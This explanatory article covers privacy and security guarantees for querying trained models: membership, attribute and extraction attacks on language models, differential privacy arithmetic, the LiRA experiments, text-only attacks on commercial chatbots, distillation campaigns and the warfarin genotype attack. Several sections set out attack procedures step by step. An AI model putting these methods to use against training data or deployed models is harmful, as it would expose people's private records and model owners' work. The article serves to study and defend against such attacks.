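# Privacy and security guarantees for querying trained machine learning models

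## What a query can reveal and what a guarantee means

Privacy and security guarantees for querying a trained machine learning model are limits on what can go wrong when people send it inputs and read its answers. Some of these limits are proved, and others are only measured. Most use of machine learning now takes this form. Someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot, or a bank that sends card payments to a fraud detector in the cloud, has no copy of the model to inspect. The model's answers can still reveal information about the people whose data it was trained on, and the queries reveal information about whoever sends them.

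A model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it with an algorithm that changes the parameters in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A classifier learns to label inputs, and a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and answering a query means running the function on a new input, which doesn't require the training data. But the parameters depend on the training records, so a record that changed them enough can have a detectable effect on the answers.

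How easily an outsider can read that trace depends partly on the interface. Some services, including many spam filters, return only a label. Others add a confidence score. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one token. The interface may return only the resulting text, or it may include some of the probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compared commercial interfaces. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned no probabilities, Azure's OpenAI service returned them for the five most likely tokens, and those for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini returned them for the twenty most likely.

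Hiding the probabilities gives limited protection. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes PETAL, an attack that needs only generated text. PETAL scores how close in meaning the model's generated token is to the actual next token in a document suspected of being in the training data, and uses that score in place of the missing probability. On five open language models, it did about as well as advanced attacks that see the probabilities, though all of these attacks could still be weak.

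### Four things to protect, and from whom

Most of the research concerns the training records. The adversary is a user of the service, possibly anonymous, with query-only access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's parameters. The mere presence of a record in the training data can be sensitive. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such attacks, gives the example of a model that a hospital trains on patients with one infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a person's file was in the data learns that the person had the disease.

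The user's query also needs protection from the company that runs the model, anyone who breaks into its servers, and any middleman on the way. Oualha (2025) notes in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, that models normally receive input unprotected and that even innocuous questions can add up to a profile of someone's interests and habits. *Афера десятилетия*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, describes a report by Anthropic claiming that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, both competitors of Anthropic, silently passed their customers' requests to Claude, and that the requests contained passwords, financial reports and company source code. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes another way queries are exposed, through a trade in logs of other people's conversations with American models.

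The model's parameters are worth protecting because training costs so much, and the adversary is again a user, often a rival company. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term "model extraction" for attacks that draw out information about the model itself. A rival may not need the parameters, because it can train its own model on the answers and get similar abilities with quite different parameters. Engineers call this distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of the practice in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). Theft of the parameters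 would also endanger the training records, since the thief could then attack them with full access to the model.

A guarantee can also cover correctness, meaning that the user gets the answers the named model would have produced. The threat here is the operator or a reseller. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they bill for, which is hard for a customer to detect from outputs alone. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares the answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprints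 are probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution but not proof.

Training records and parameters need protection from the user, while the privacy of queries and the correctness of answers need protection from the operator. A measure that addresses one of these concerns may not address the others. For example, noise that hides a training record does not hide a prompt from the company that receives it.

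### Attacks as games

Researchers define attacks on training records precisely by using an idea from cryptography, a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker, who must guess something at the end. In the simplest game for membership inference, the attacker tries to decide whether a particular record was in the training data. The challenger draws a training set from some population and flips a coin. If it lands heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set, and if tails, a fresh record from the population. The challenger then trains the model and gives the attacker the record. The attacker, who has access to the model, guesses how the coin landed. The rules can restrict that access to queries, and can cap the number of queries by having the interface return nothing after the N-th.

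The target can also be a person with many records, which makes the attack easier because each record gives the attacker another chance to find evidence. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) studies this case for language models that return only text. It argues that real complaints about privacy and copyright concern people and works more than single text samples.

In attribute inference, the attacker receives a record with a sensitive field missing, such as a patient's file without the diagnosis, and must fill in that field correctly. In reconstruction, the attacker must produce an entire training record, exactly or within some tolerance. The strictest version gives the attacker all the other training records and a list of candidates for the missing one, with their probabilities. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output text from its training data word for word, or nearly so. The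 attacker may want a particular passage or accept any training text.

A success rate means little until one knows how often the attacker would have won without the model. Call that rate the prior, and the rate with access to the model the posterior. The attacker's advantage is then

advantage = (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior),

which is 0 when the model is no help and 1 when the attacker always wins. If 90% of patients do not have a certain condition, an attacker who always guesses "no" is right 90% of the time. Suppose that access to the model lifts this to 92%. The advantage is 0.2, a good deal less impressive than the 92% and a good deal more than the two points of difference. Even that gain may have little to do with the patient's own file. A model that has learned which symptoms go with which condition helps an attacker guess about anybody, including people who never entered the data.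 Salem and colleagues therefore keep the game about members of the training set apart from the same game about the population at large, and note that people disagree on whether success in the population game is a privacy violation at all.

Extraction does not fit the formula. Liu and colleagues point out that it has no prior to subtract, so it is measured by the probability that the model outputs the protected text. A novel's publisher will object to a chatbot that prints a famous passage even if the passage is easy to guess.

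Average measures of a membership attack's success can also hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies one member in a hundred with certainty and guesses blindly about everyone else. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is 50.25%. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member, is 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Both figures are barely better than guessing, even though the attack exposes one member in a hundred. Researchers therefore now also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging only a set share of non-members, such as 0.1%. At that setting, blind guessing would find 0.1% of members, and this attack would find about 1.1%.

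A failed attack shows only that one method with one budget found little. NIST observes that defences in this field are mostly adopted because evidence of this kind suggests they work, and that new attacks may break them. A privacy proof would have to cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, and differential privacy is the standard way to get such a proof.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces an output, whether that procedure is a whole training run or a service that answers questions. Take two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

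Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Including one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times what it would be without that record, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

Damien Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, illustrates differential privacy with an old survey technique. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. Someone whose true answer is "no" therefore says "no" with probability 3/4, while someone whose true answer is "yes" says "no" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. No single reply proves what that respondent's true answer is, but over a thousand replies the randomness nearly averages out, so the true proportion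 can be estimated. Private machine learning uses the same principle, but with random noise instead of coin tosses.

When δ = 0, the formula means that seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds that a person is in the data by at most e^ε. For ε = 2, e² is about 7.39, so an attacker who starts from even odds can reach odds of at most 7.39 to 1. That corresponds to being right at most e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 88% of the time. In the membership game, this limits the attacker's advantage to 0.76 and the AUC to 0.88.

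That sounds like feeble protection. The picture changes for an attacker who wants to avoid false accusations, because the definition also implies that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker identifies at most 0.74% of the members. Among 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members, for example, the attacker wrongly accuses 100 non-members and correctly accuses at most 739 members. As before, at most about 88% of the accusations are correct, but more than 99% of the members go undetected. To classify 88% of the whole group correctly, the attacker would have to wrongly accuse 12% of the non-members.

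The same arithmetic for other values of ε, with δ at 0, gives these ceilings:

| ε | Share of correct guesses from even odds | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8 the formula guarantees almost nothing. Practitioners who use values near that often point out that the ceilings apply to the worst procedure that could have a given ε, and that real training procedures tend to be more private. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analysed one private training run in full and showed that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate finds at most 61% of members. Based on the run's ε alone, at δ = 10⁻⁵, the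 limit would be 99.95%.

How much an attacker can gain also depends heavily on its prior. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6. Under a standard analysis, an attribute inference attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over its prior, while the paper's tighter analysis limits the gain to 52. For an attacker trying to learn whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the gain is below 0.001 points.

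Setting the false positive rate to zero in the inequality above leaves only the allowance δ, so an attacker might identify up to that share of members with no risk of error. δ therefore has to be very small, and it has to be reported alongside ε. The same procedure satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, with ε shrinking as δ grows, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) warns that whoever reports the guarantee can pick the δ that makes ε look good. Gomez and colleagues give a case in which ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

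The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record in the phrase "differ in one record". This is called the privacy unit, and the stated ε applies to nothing larger. Desfontaines gives the example of a company that publishes the number of suggestions it has received, where each customer may send up to five. Noise that protects one suggestion at ε protects a customer who sent five only at 5ε. If ε is 2, that customer's ε is 10, which is beyond the last row of the table. With language models, the record is often a stretch of text of fixed length, so a person whose name and address appear in fifty stretches has far less protection than the stated ε suggests. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), one expert remarks that people discuss the privacy unit less than the privacy loss, and another that documentation of real deployments tends to overlook it.

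Two rules make differential privacy usable for a service that answers many questions. The first is composition, which means that privacy losses add up. If one output is ε₁-private and a second, which may depend on the first, is ε₂-private, then the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the formal statement. Two answers at ε = 2 correspond to the ε = 4 row of the table, and a thousand answers at ε = 0.01 add up to 10. Simple addition overstates the loss when there are many answers, and tighter accounting methods exist, but the total still grows. The total also has to include everyone's queries, since attackers can pool what they learn and a per-account limit would do little to stop someone with 24,000 accounts.

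The other rule, post-processing, is that anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the data, causes no further privacy loss. Private training adds noise during training so that the parameters themselves are private. Every later answer is then post-processing, so the number of queries doesn't affect the guarantee. Private prediction trains without noise and protects only the answers, so it has to track the number of queries. Private training also protects against someone who has the parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) counts this as a drawback for deployed language models, because they expose only their outputs and don't need the extra protection. That argument assumes that nobody steals the model.

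A differential privacy guarantee limits several kinds of attack. Kulynych and colleagues proved that an attacker's success rate at attribute inference or reconstruction cannot exceed the true positive rate of the best membership inference attack whose false positive rate equals the prior, the chance that a blind guess is right. At ε = 2, if a blind guess at a missing field would be right 0.1% of the time, access to the model can raise that to at most 0.74%.

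For extraction the cover is partial. Liu and colleagues cite a bound on reconstruction under which the attacker succeeds with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/prior) + δ.

For a random nine-digit number, with a prior of one in a billion, the ceiling on the extraction probability at ε = 2 is about seven in a billion plus δ. For a passage so well known that a model trained without this copy would complete it nine times in ten, the ceiling is 98.5%. The bound limits how much one record adds, and a model can usually complete the well-known passage without that record. Nobody can estimate the prior well for ordinary prose, so the ceiling is hard to compute. Liu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy does not constrain extraction, which seems too strong for unique secrets but right for well-known or often-repeated text. They propose measuring extraction by the number of queries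 an attacker should expect to need before a protected passage comes out.

### Why training is a separate problem

All of this assumes that the attacker can only query the model. NIST treats attacks during training as a separate class, because there the attacker may control some of the data, labels, parameters or code. Limits on queries do not constrain such an attacker. Someone who can read the raw records does not need to infer them, and someone who can add or change records can plant behaviour in the model before anyone queries it (poisoning). An attacker can also combine interference in training with queries. Salem and colleagues cite work in which a participant in joint training contributes records crafted to make the model leak more about the other participants' data.

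Differential privacy still protects a person's record when an attacker can both plant training data and query the model, because its definition already lets the attacker choose every other record. It protects the model's correctness much less, since the influence it allows grows with each record the attacker plants. The guarantee also assumes that whoever runs the training adds the required noise and keeps the raw data private, which nobody can check by querying the model.

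## Membership inference against language models: the test with 4,000 reference models

Most language models come with no proof of privacy, so outsiders know about their leaks only from attacks that researchers have tried. The strongest membership attacks require the attacker to train many extra models for comparison. This takes so much computation that researchers did not run these attacks on language models at a realistic scale until 2025.

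### How the likelihood ratio attack works

Simple membership attacks use the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct output, averaged over tokens for a text. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. But records that are easy to predict have a low loss in any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and held back another 25,000. An attack that flagged images with a low loss as training images was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

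Their remedy, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), compares the loss on a record with the losses expected for that record. It has four steps.

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains a set of reference models with the target's design and training recipe. About half of them train on the record in question.
2. The attacker computes the record's loss on every reference model, which gives one group of losses from models that trained on the record and another from models that did not.
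3. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group, which takes two means and two standard deviations.
4. The attacker gets the target model's loss on the record and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio. If it exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member, and a higher threshold means fewer false accusations.

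Suppose the record is an email. Models that trained on it have a mean loss of 2.0 on it, models that did not have a mean loss of 2.3, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups. The target's loss is 2.0. That value lies at the peak of the first curve and 1.5 standard deviations from the peak of the second, so

likelihood ratio = e^((2.3 − 2.0)² / (2 × 0.2²)) = e^1.125 ≈ 3.1.

The observed loss is about three times as likely if the email was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who initially thought membership was 50% likely would now think it 75% likely, and one who started at 1% would now be at about 3%. A loss of 1.8 would give a ratio of about 14, and a loss of 2.15, halfway between the means, would give exactly 1. To keep false positives at 0.1%, the attacker could claim membership only when the loss fell below 1.68, which would happen for about 5.6% of members like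 this email.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that no other test finds more members than this ratio at the same false positive rate, provided the tester knows both distributions exactly. LiRA only approximates them, since it reduces a whole model to one loss and fits normal curves to a limited number of values. Even so, Carlini and colleagues found about ten times as many members with it as earlier attacks did at low false positive rates.

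An attacker using LiRA needs the model's loss on a chosen text, knowledge of how the model was trained, data similar to its training data and a lot of computing power. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has none of these, so the attack is useful mainly for testing how much a far better equipped adversary could learn.

### Thousands of models trained on web text

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models had from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They were trained on text from C4, a public collection of web pages, and the largest training sets held about 50 million records. For each experiment, the researchers took twice as many records as a model needed and trained each model on a random half.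 Members and non-members therefore differed only by chance, and each record was in the training data of about 64 of the 128 reference models.

Their main runs followed common practice for large models, with a single pass through the data and about 20 tokens of text per parameter. LiRA then had these AUCs:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
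| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

All of them beat guessing, but none reached an AUC of 0.7. If every record behaved like the email above, with two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 would mean the curves were about half as far apart as in that example. More reference models would hardly have helped, because increasing the number from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

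Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal scores across model sizes, since the training data grew in step with the model, so the uneven pattern surprised them. They offer possible reasons without settling on one. When they fixed the training set at about 8.3 million records, leakage simply rose with model size.

The number of passes through the data mattered much more. A model with 140 million parameters, trained on 7 million records, went from an AUC of 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. (Its first-pass score is below the 0.683 in the table, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to different learning rates.) With only 524,000 records, the same design reached 0.864 after two passes and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect after thirteen. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests a way to monitor this effect. In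 its experiments on classifiers, LiRA's success closely followed the ratio of a model's loss on unseen data to its loss on its training data. A developer can calculate that ratio without training any reference models.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, and found that 713 were. Starting from even odds, this 71% success rate is close to the 73% maximum that differential privacy with ε = 1 would allow. A better attack might have a higher success rate against the same model. They then tested whether the model would reproduce any of the 713 records, by prompting it with the first 50 tokens of each and calculating the probability of the next 50. Even the easiest record to extract had a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to be 90% sure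 of getting it at least once. An attacker may therefore be able to infer that a text was in the training data without being able to extract it in practice, a distinction that the section on extracting books discusses further. These were small models trained for one pass over the data, so the result is weak evidence about larger models or about text that appears many times in the data.

### What the average hides

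An AUC of 0.68 is an average over millions of records. To see how much the attack's success varied between records, Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of 16.8 million records and attacked each model in turn, using the others as reference models. For each record, they then counted how often LiRA correctly flagged it across the roughly 64 models trained on it. The average rate was 54.3%. The distribution was skewed, with many records close to 50%, which is no better than chance, and many others above 60%.

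The most exposed records in the 140-million-parameter model tended to be longer, to use rarer words, and to contain symbols outside the model's vocabulary. Records used late in training were also easier to detect, probably because less training followed to weaken their effect on the model. By these criteria, a long letter full of unusual names and diagnoses would be more exposed than a page of standard legal text, and would also do more harm if it leaked.

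A record's exposure also depends on chance. The rate at which LiRA flagged a given record varied between target models with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so a record that stood out in one training run could be indistinguishable in the next. If a developer attacks a finished model and finds little, that result is therefore weaker evidence about the next model trained on the same data.

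The AUC averages over all false positive rates, so it can rise even when the attack gets worse at very low ones. During the ten-pass run it rose steadily, but at very low false positive rates the attack found fewer members after the later passes than after the earlier ones.

### Attacks that see only text

Several attacks from 2026 don't need the loss, and their reported scores are higher than LiRA's. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) present SimMIA, which works through a text word by word. At each position, the attacker samples the model's next word several times and measures how close in meaning the samples are to the real next word. The attacker then repeats this with a few passages known to be outside the training data placed in front of the text. These passages tend to worsen the predictions more for members than for non-members, so the attack uses the ratio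 of the two scores. With ten samples per word, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.754 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.757 on GPT-5-Chat and 0.867 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, try to estimate the missing loss. They also sample the next word repeatedly, but they use the samples to estimate the real word's probability, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. The average logarithm of these probabilities over the text is a rough substitute for the loss. Their final score compares this average when the text follows seven passages presumed to be in the training data with the average when it follows seven presumed to be outside it. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack found 67.3% of members for GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an average of 42.0%.

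The AUC on GPT-5-Chat was 0.910. It would be strange if ten sampled words per position revealed more about membership than exact losses and 128 reference models. GPT-5-Chat might leak far more than the models that Hayes and colleagues trained, but a simpler explanation is the way the test separates its two groups.

### Why a split by date inflates the scores

Outsiders don't know what commercial models trained on, so they cannot take a random half of the training data as Hayes and colleagues did. Yi and Li instead built a test set called WikiMIA-25, which Niu and colleagues also used. Its members are Wikipedia texts about events from 2015 and 2016, which any large model has presumably trained on. Its non-members are texts about events from March to September 2025, which happened too late to be in the tested models' training data. For the commercial models, both teams used 120 short texts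 of each kind.

The two groups differ in much more than membership. A reader who had never used the model could sort most of the texts by the dates, people and events they mention. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared published attacks with "blind" baselines, which never query the model. They started with the original WikiMIA set, whose members are event pages from before 2017 and whose non-members date from 2023 or later. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members. A rule that flagged any text without a date from 2023 or later found 52.3%, and a simple classifier based only on which words appeared found 94.7%.

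Blind baselines also beat the best reported attacks on the seven other test sets that Das and colleagues examined. Narrowing the gap in time reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In one set, which compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, the March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a template for a conference with a deadline that month.

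A high score on such a set therefore cannot show that the attacks learned anything from the models, though they may have. WikiMIA-25 leaves a gap of more than eight years between its groups, up from six in the original. Both teams compared their attacks only with others that query a model.

Niu and colleagues' method may be especially sensitive to the dates. The passages they place in front of each text come from the same test set, so the "member" passages are from 2015–16 and the "non-member" passages are from 2025. A text scores highly when it is easier to predict after the old passages than after the new ones, which would probably be true of a text from 2016 even if the model had never trained on it. Their results on the original WikiMIA depend heavily on these passages. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the AUC was 0.588 without them and 0.848 with them. It fell to 0.565 when they instead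 used correctly labelled passages from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Niu and colleagues also tested their attack on MIMIR, which is drawn from the Pile, a public training collection with a held-out portion. On ordinary web pages the AUC was between 0.526 and 0.569 for models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These scores are no better than LiRA's weaker results and much more believable. The scores were far higher for computer code (0.87 to 0.91) and mathematics exercises (0.92 to 0.95), where even an attack that uses only the loss does well. Either such texts leak more than prose, or the training and held-out texts in these categories differ in some way that a random split would have removed.

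Small test sets also add uncertainty. After setting aside passages for the attack, Niu and colleagues had 113 non-members left, so a 5% false positive rate allowed only five to be mislabeled as members. When they reran SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, its AUC was 0.605, compared with the 0.867 that Yi and Li had reported. The share of members it found at a 5% false positive rate fell from 51.3% to 6.2%.

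### Fair tests on fine-tuned models

Some recent attacks work well even when tested with fairly chosen non-members. They target fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller, often private dataset.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record, such as who wrote a security report or which hospital treated a fictional patient. If the target model answers at least two correctly, the attacker calls the record a member. The average AUC across six models and four datasets was 0.873. The researchers split each dataset in half and fine-tuned the models on one half, and all the data was newer than the models' original training data, so the test does not separate members from non-members by date.

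The models' training limits what the result shows. The member halves held between 432 and 5,000 records, and the open models made 100 passes over them, or 200 in one case. Hayes and colleagues had already shown near-perfect attacks after far fewer passes over far more data. The quiz is also poorly suited to confident accusations. A model that guessed at random among four options would get two or more answers right for 26% of records. Even if the attacker required four correct answers, random guessing would produce them for 0.4% of non-members, so the attack could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

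A more ordinary amount of fine-tuning is enough to leak membership, though. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compare a fine-tuned model's loss with the original model's over short stretches of text, and count the stretches where fine-tuning lowered the loss. Averaging over the whole text works less well, because a few technical terms that fine-tuning made much easier to predict can dominate the average for members and non-members alike. Over eleven datasets, the attack had an average AUC of 0.839 and found 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, against 5.2% for the best earlier method. In a run that the team analysed closely, the model had made only three passes over 10,000 texts, and the non-members were held out from the same source.

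Unlike PopQuiz, this attack needs the loss on every token, which many services do not return. The fair tests suggest that the risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer or patient records and then lets people query it than when a model is trained with a single pass over web text.

### Why hiding the probabilities is a weak defence

Anyone can estimate a text-only service's hidden probabilities by asking it for the next word of the same text a hundred times and counting the answers. A word with a probability of 0.3 will come up about 30 times, give or take five. Words with very low probabilities may never come up, so both text-only attacks give credit for similar meanings.

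Label-only attacks use the model's chosen output but no score. Yi and Li compared one of them, PETAL, with an attack that uses the exact loss. On the original WikiMIA, averaged over four open models, PETAL had AUCs of 0.638, 0.621 and 0.665 for texts of three lengths, and the loss attack had 0.650, 0.614 and 0.671. The difference was larger on MIMIR, where PETAL had 0.688 and the loss attack had 0.744 for the biggest model. PETAL requires knowing how the model splits text into tokens, which some services keep secret.

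Probabilities help a stronger attack more. When Yi and Li ran SimMIA on GPT-4.1-mini, its AUC was 0.853 from text alone and 0.937 with the probabilities that the interface offered. Both figures come from WikiMIA-25 and are probably too high, but they were measured on the same texts, so the difference gives some idea of what a service gains by hiding the probabilities. Hiding them makes the attack less accurate but, unlike private prediction, puts no limit on what an attacker can learn. Instructions to the model did not prevent the attack either. When Chen, Ma and colleagues ended each quiz question with a request not to mention specific examples, PopQuiz's average AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.753.

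The sampling attack by Niu and colleagues made about a thousand requests per text, taking ten samples for each word in each of three contexts. More samples make the attack more accurate. On Pythia-6.9B, its AUC rose from 0.683 with ten samples to 0.845 with a hundred. At ten samples, the experiment on GPT-5-Chat cost $267, a little over a dollar per text.

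## Attribute inference: guessing a patient's genes from a warfarin dosing model

Attribute inference means guessing what a person's record contains, whereas a membership attack shows at most that the record was in the training data. Researchers still disagree about whether a correct guess means that the model leaked anything. The disagreement goes back to *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which used a warfarin dosing model to guess patients' genes.

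Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little can lead to a stroke, too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose varies about ten-fold between people. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of blood tests. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the variation, so researchers have built models that predict the dose from these genes and attributes such as age, height, weight and race. Hospitals often keep the patient data private, while the models appear in journals. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which predicts the dose from a weighted sum of the patient's attributes, to data from 2,644 patients and held back another 853 for comparison.

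### How the attack works

The attacker wants a patient's VKORC1 genotype, which is G/G, A/G or A/A. They know the patient's age, height, weight, race and stable warfarin dose, and they can query the model. They also know how common each attribute value is and how large the model's errors tend to be, both of which medical papers often publish. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker writes out every complete record that fits the known facts, with each of the three genotypes and each possible value of anything else they don't know.
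2. They query the model with each record and note the predicted dose.
3. They weight each record by how likely the patient's actual dose is, given that prediction, and by how common the record's values are.
4. They add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the highest total.

Fredrikson and colleagues showed that no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average if the attacker knows nothing else and treats the attributes as independent.

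In this invented example, a patient's settled dose is 21 mg a week, and the attacker knows everything about her except this genotype. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a study of warfarin models, reports an average error of 10 to 11 mg a week for a properly tested linear regression. If the errors follow a normal curve, their standard deviation is about 13 mg. The shares and predicted doses below are also made up, and "fit" is the height of the normal curve at 21 mg relative to its peak.

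| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose (mg a week) | Fit with 21 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 30% | 42 | 0.27 | 0.081 | 12% |
| A/G | 36% | 32 | 0.70 | 0.252 | 38% |
| A/A | 34% | 23 | 0.99 | 0.336 | 50% |

Without the model or the dose, the attacker would guess A/G, the most common genotype, and be right 36% of the time. With both, the attacker guesses A/A and has a 50% chance of being right.

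The results on real patients were similar. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype was right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for up to 58%. A model trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, where 75% of patients have the same genotype, neither method beat always guessing that genotype. This kind of attack is limited by how strongly the gene is related to the dose.

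Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on the 853 patients who were not in the model's training data. These patients' VKORC1 genotypes were about 3 points harder to guess than those of the training patients. That gap is only about one and a half standard errors for groups of this size, but the training patients' genotypes were also easier to guess on average over 100 further splits of the data. The difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

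### What it cost to stop the attack

The researchers next tried two forms of differential privacy, one that adds noise to the regression and one that releases a noisy version of the dataset. For the regression, an ε of 1 or less removed the difference between training patients and others, and at ε = 1 the attack was only about 5 points better than guessing. At ε = 20, the noise had little effect on the attack.

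Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial to estimate the effect on patients. Some simulated patients started on the standard 10 mg a day, some on a dose from the ordinary model and some on a dose from a private model. Blood tests then guided dose adjustments, and a physiological model simulated each patient's response. At ε of 5 or less, the private models raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard dose, which uses no genetic information. There was evidence that they improved on the standard dose only at ε of 20 or more, and no setting both protected the genes and helped the patients.

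That result depends on the methods available in 2014. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* has since proposed a replacement for the noisy regression and tested it on the same consortium's data. Better methods can reduce the noise, but they don't settle whether the attack invaded anyone's privacy, a question the original study also raised.

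### A fact about patients or a leak about one patient

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) briefly states the objection. The link between genotype and dose is a scientific fact that holds for all patients, and the attack works only slightly better on patients in the training data than on others. An attacker could measure that difference only by already knowing which patients were in the training data.

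Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responded to attacks of this kind in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. He distinguished private information, the "secrets that you can keep by withholding your data", from other personal facts that can be inferred from data you had no part in. Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016) cite this distinction in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*. Ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography made the same case in June 2021 in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that his cancer risk is raised. The specialists argue that those studies didn't violate his privacy, because otherwise all science would be a privacy attack.

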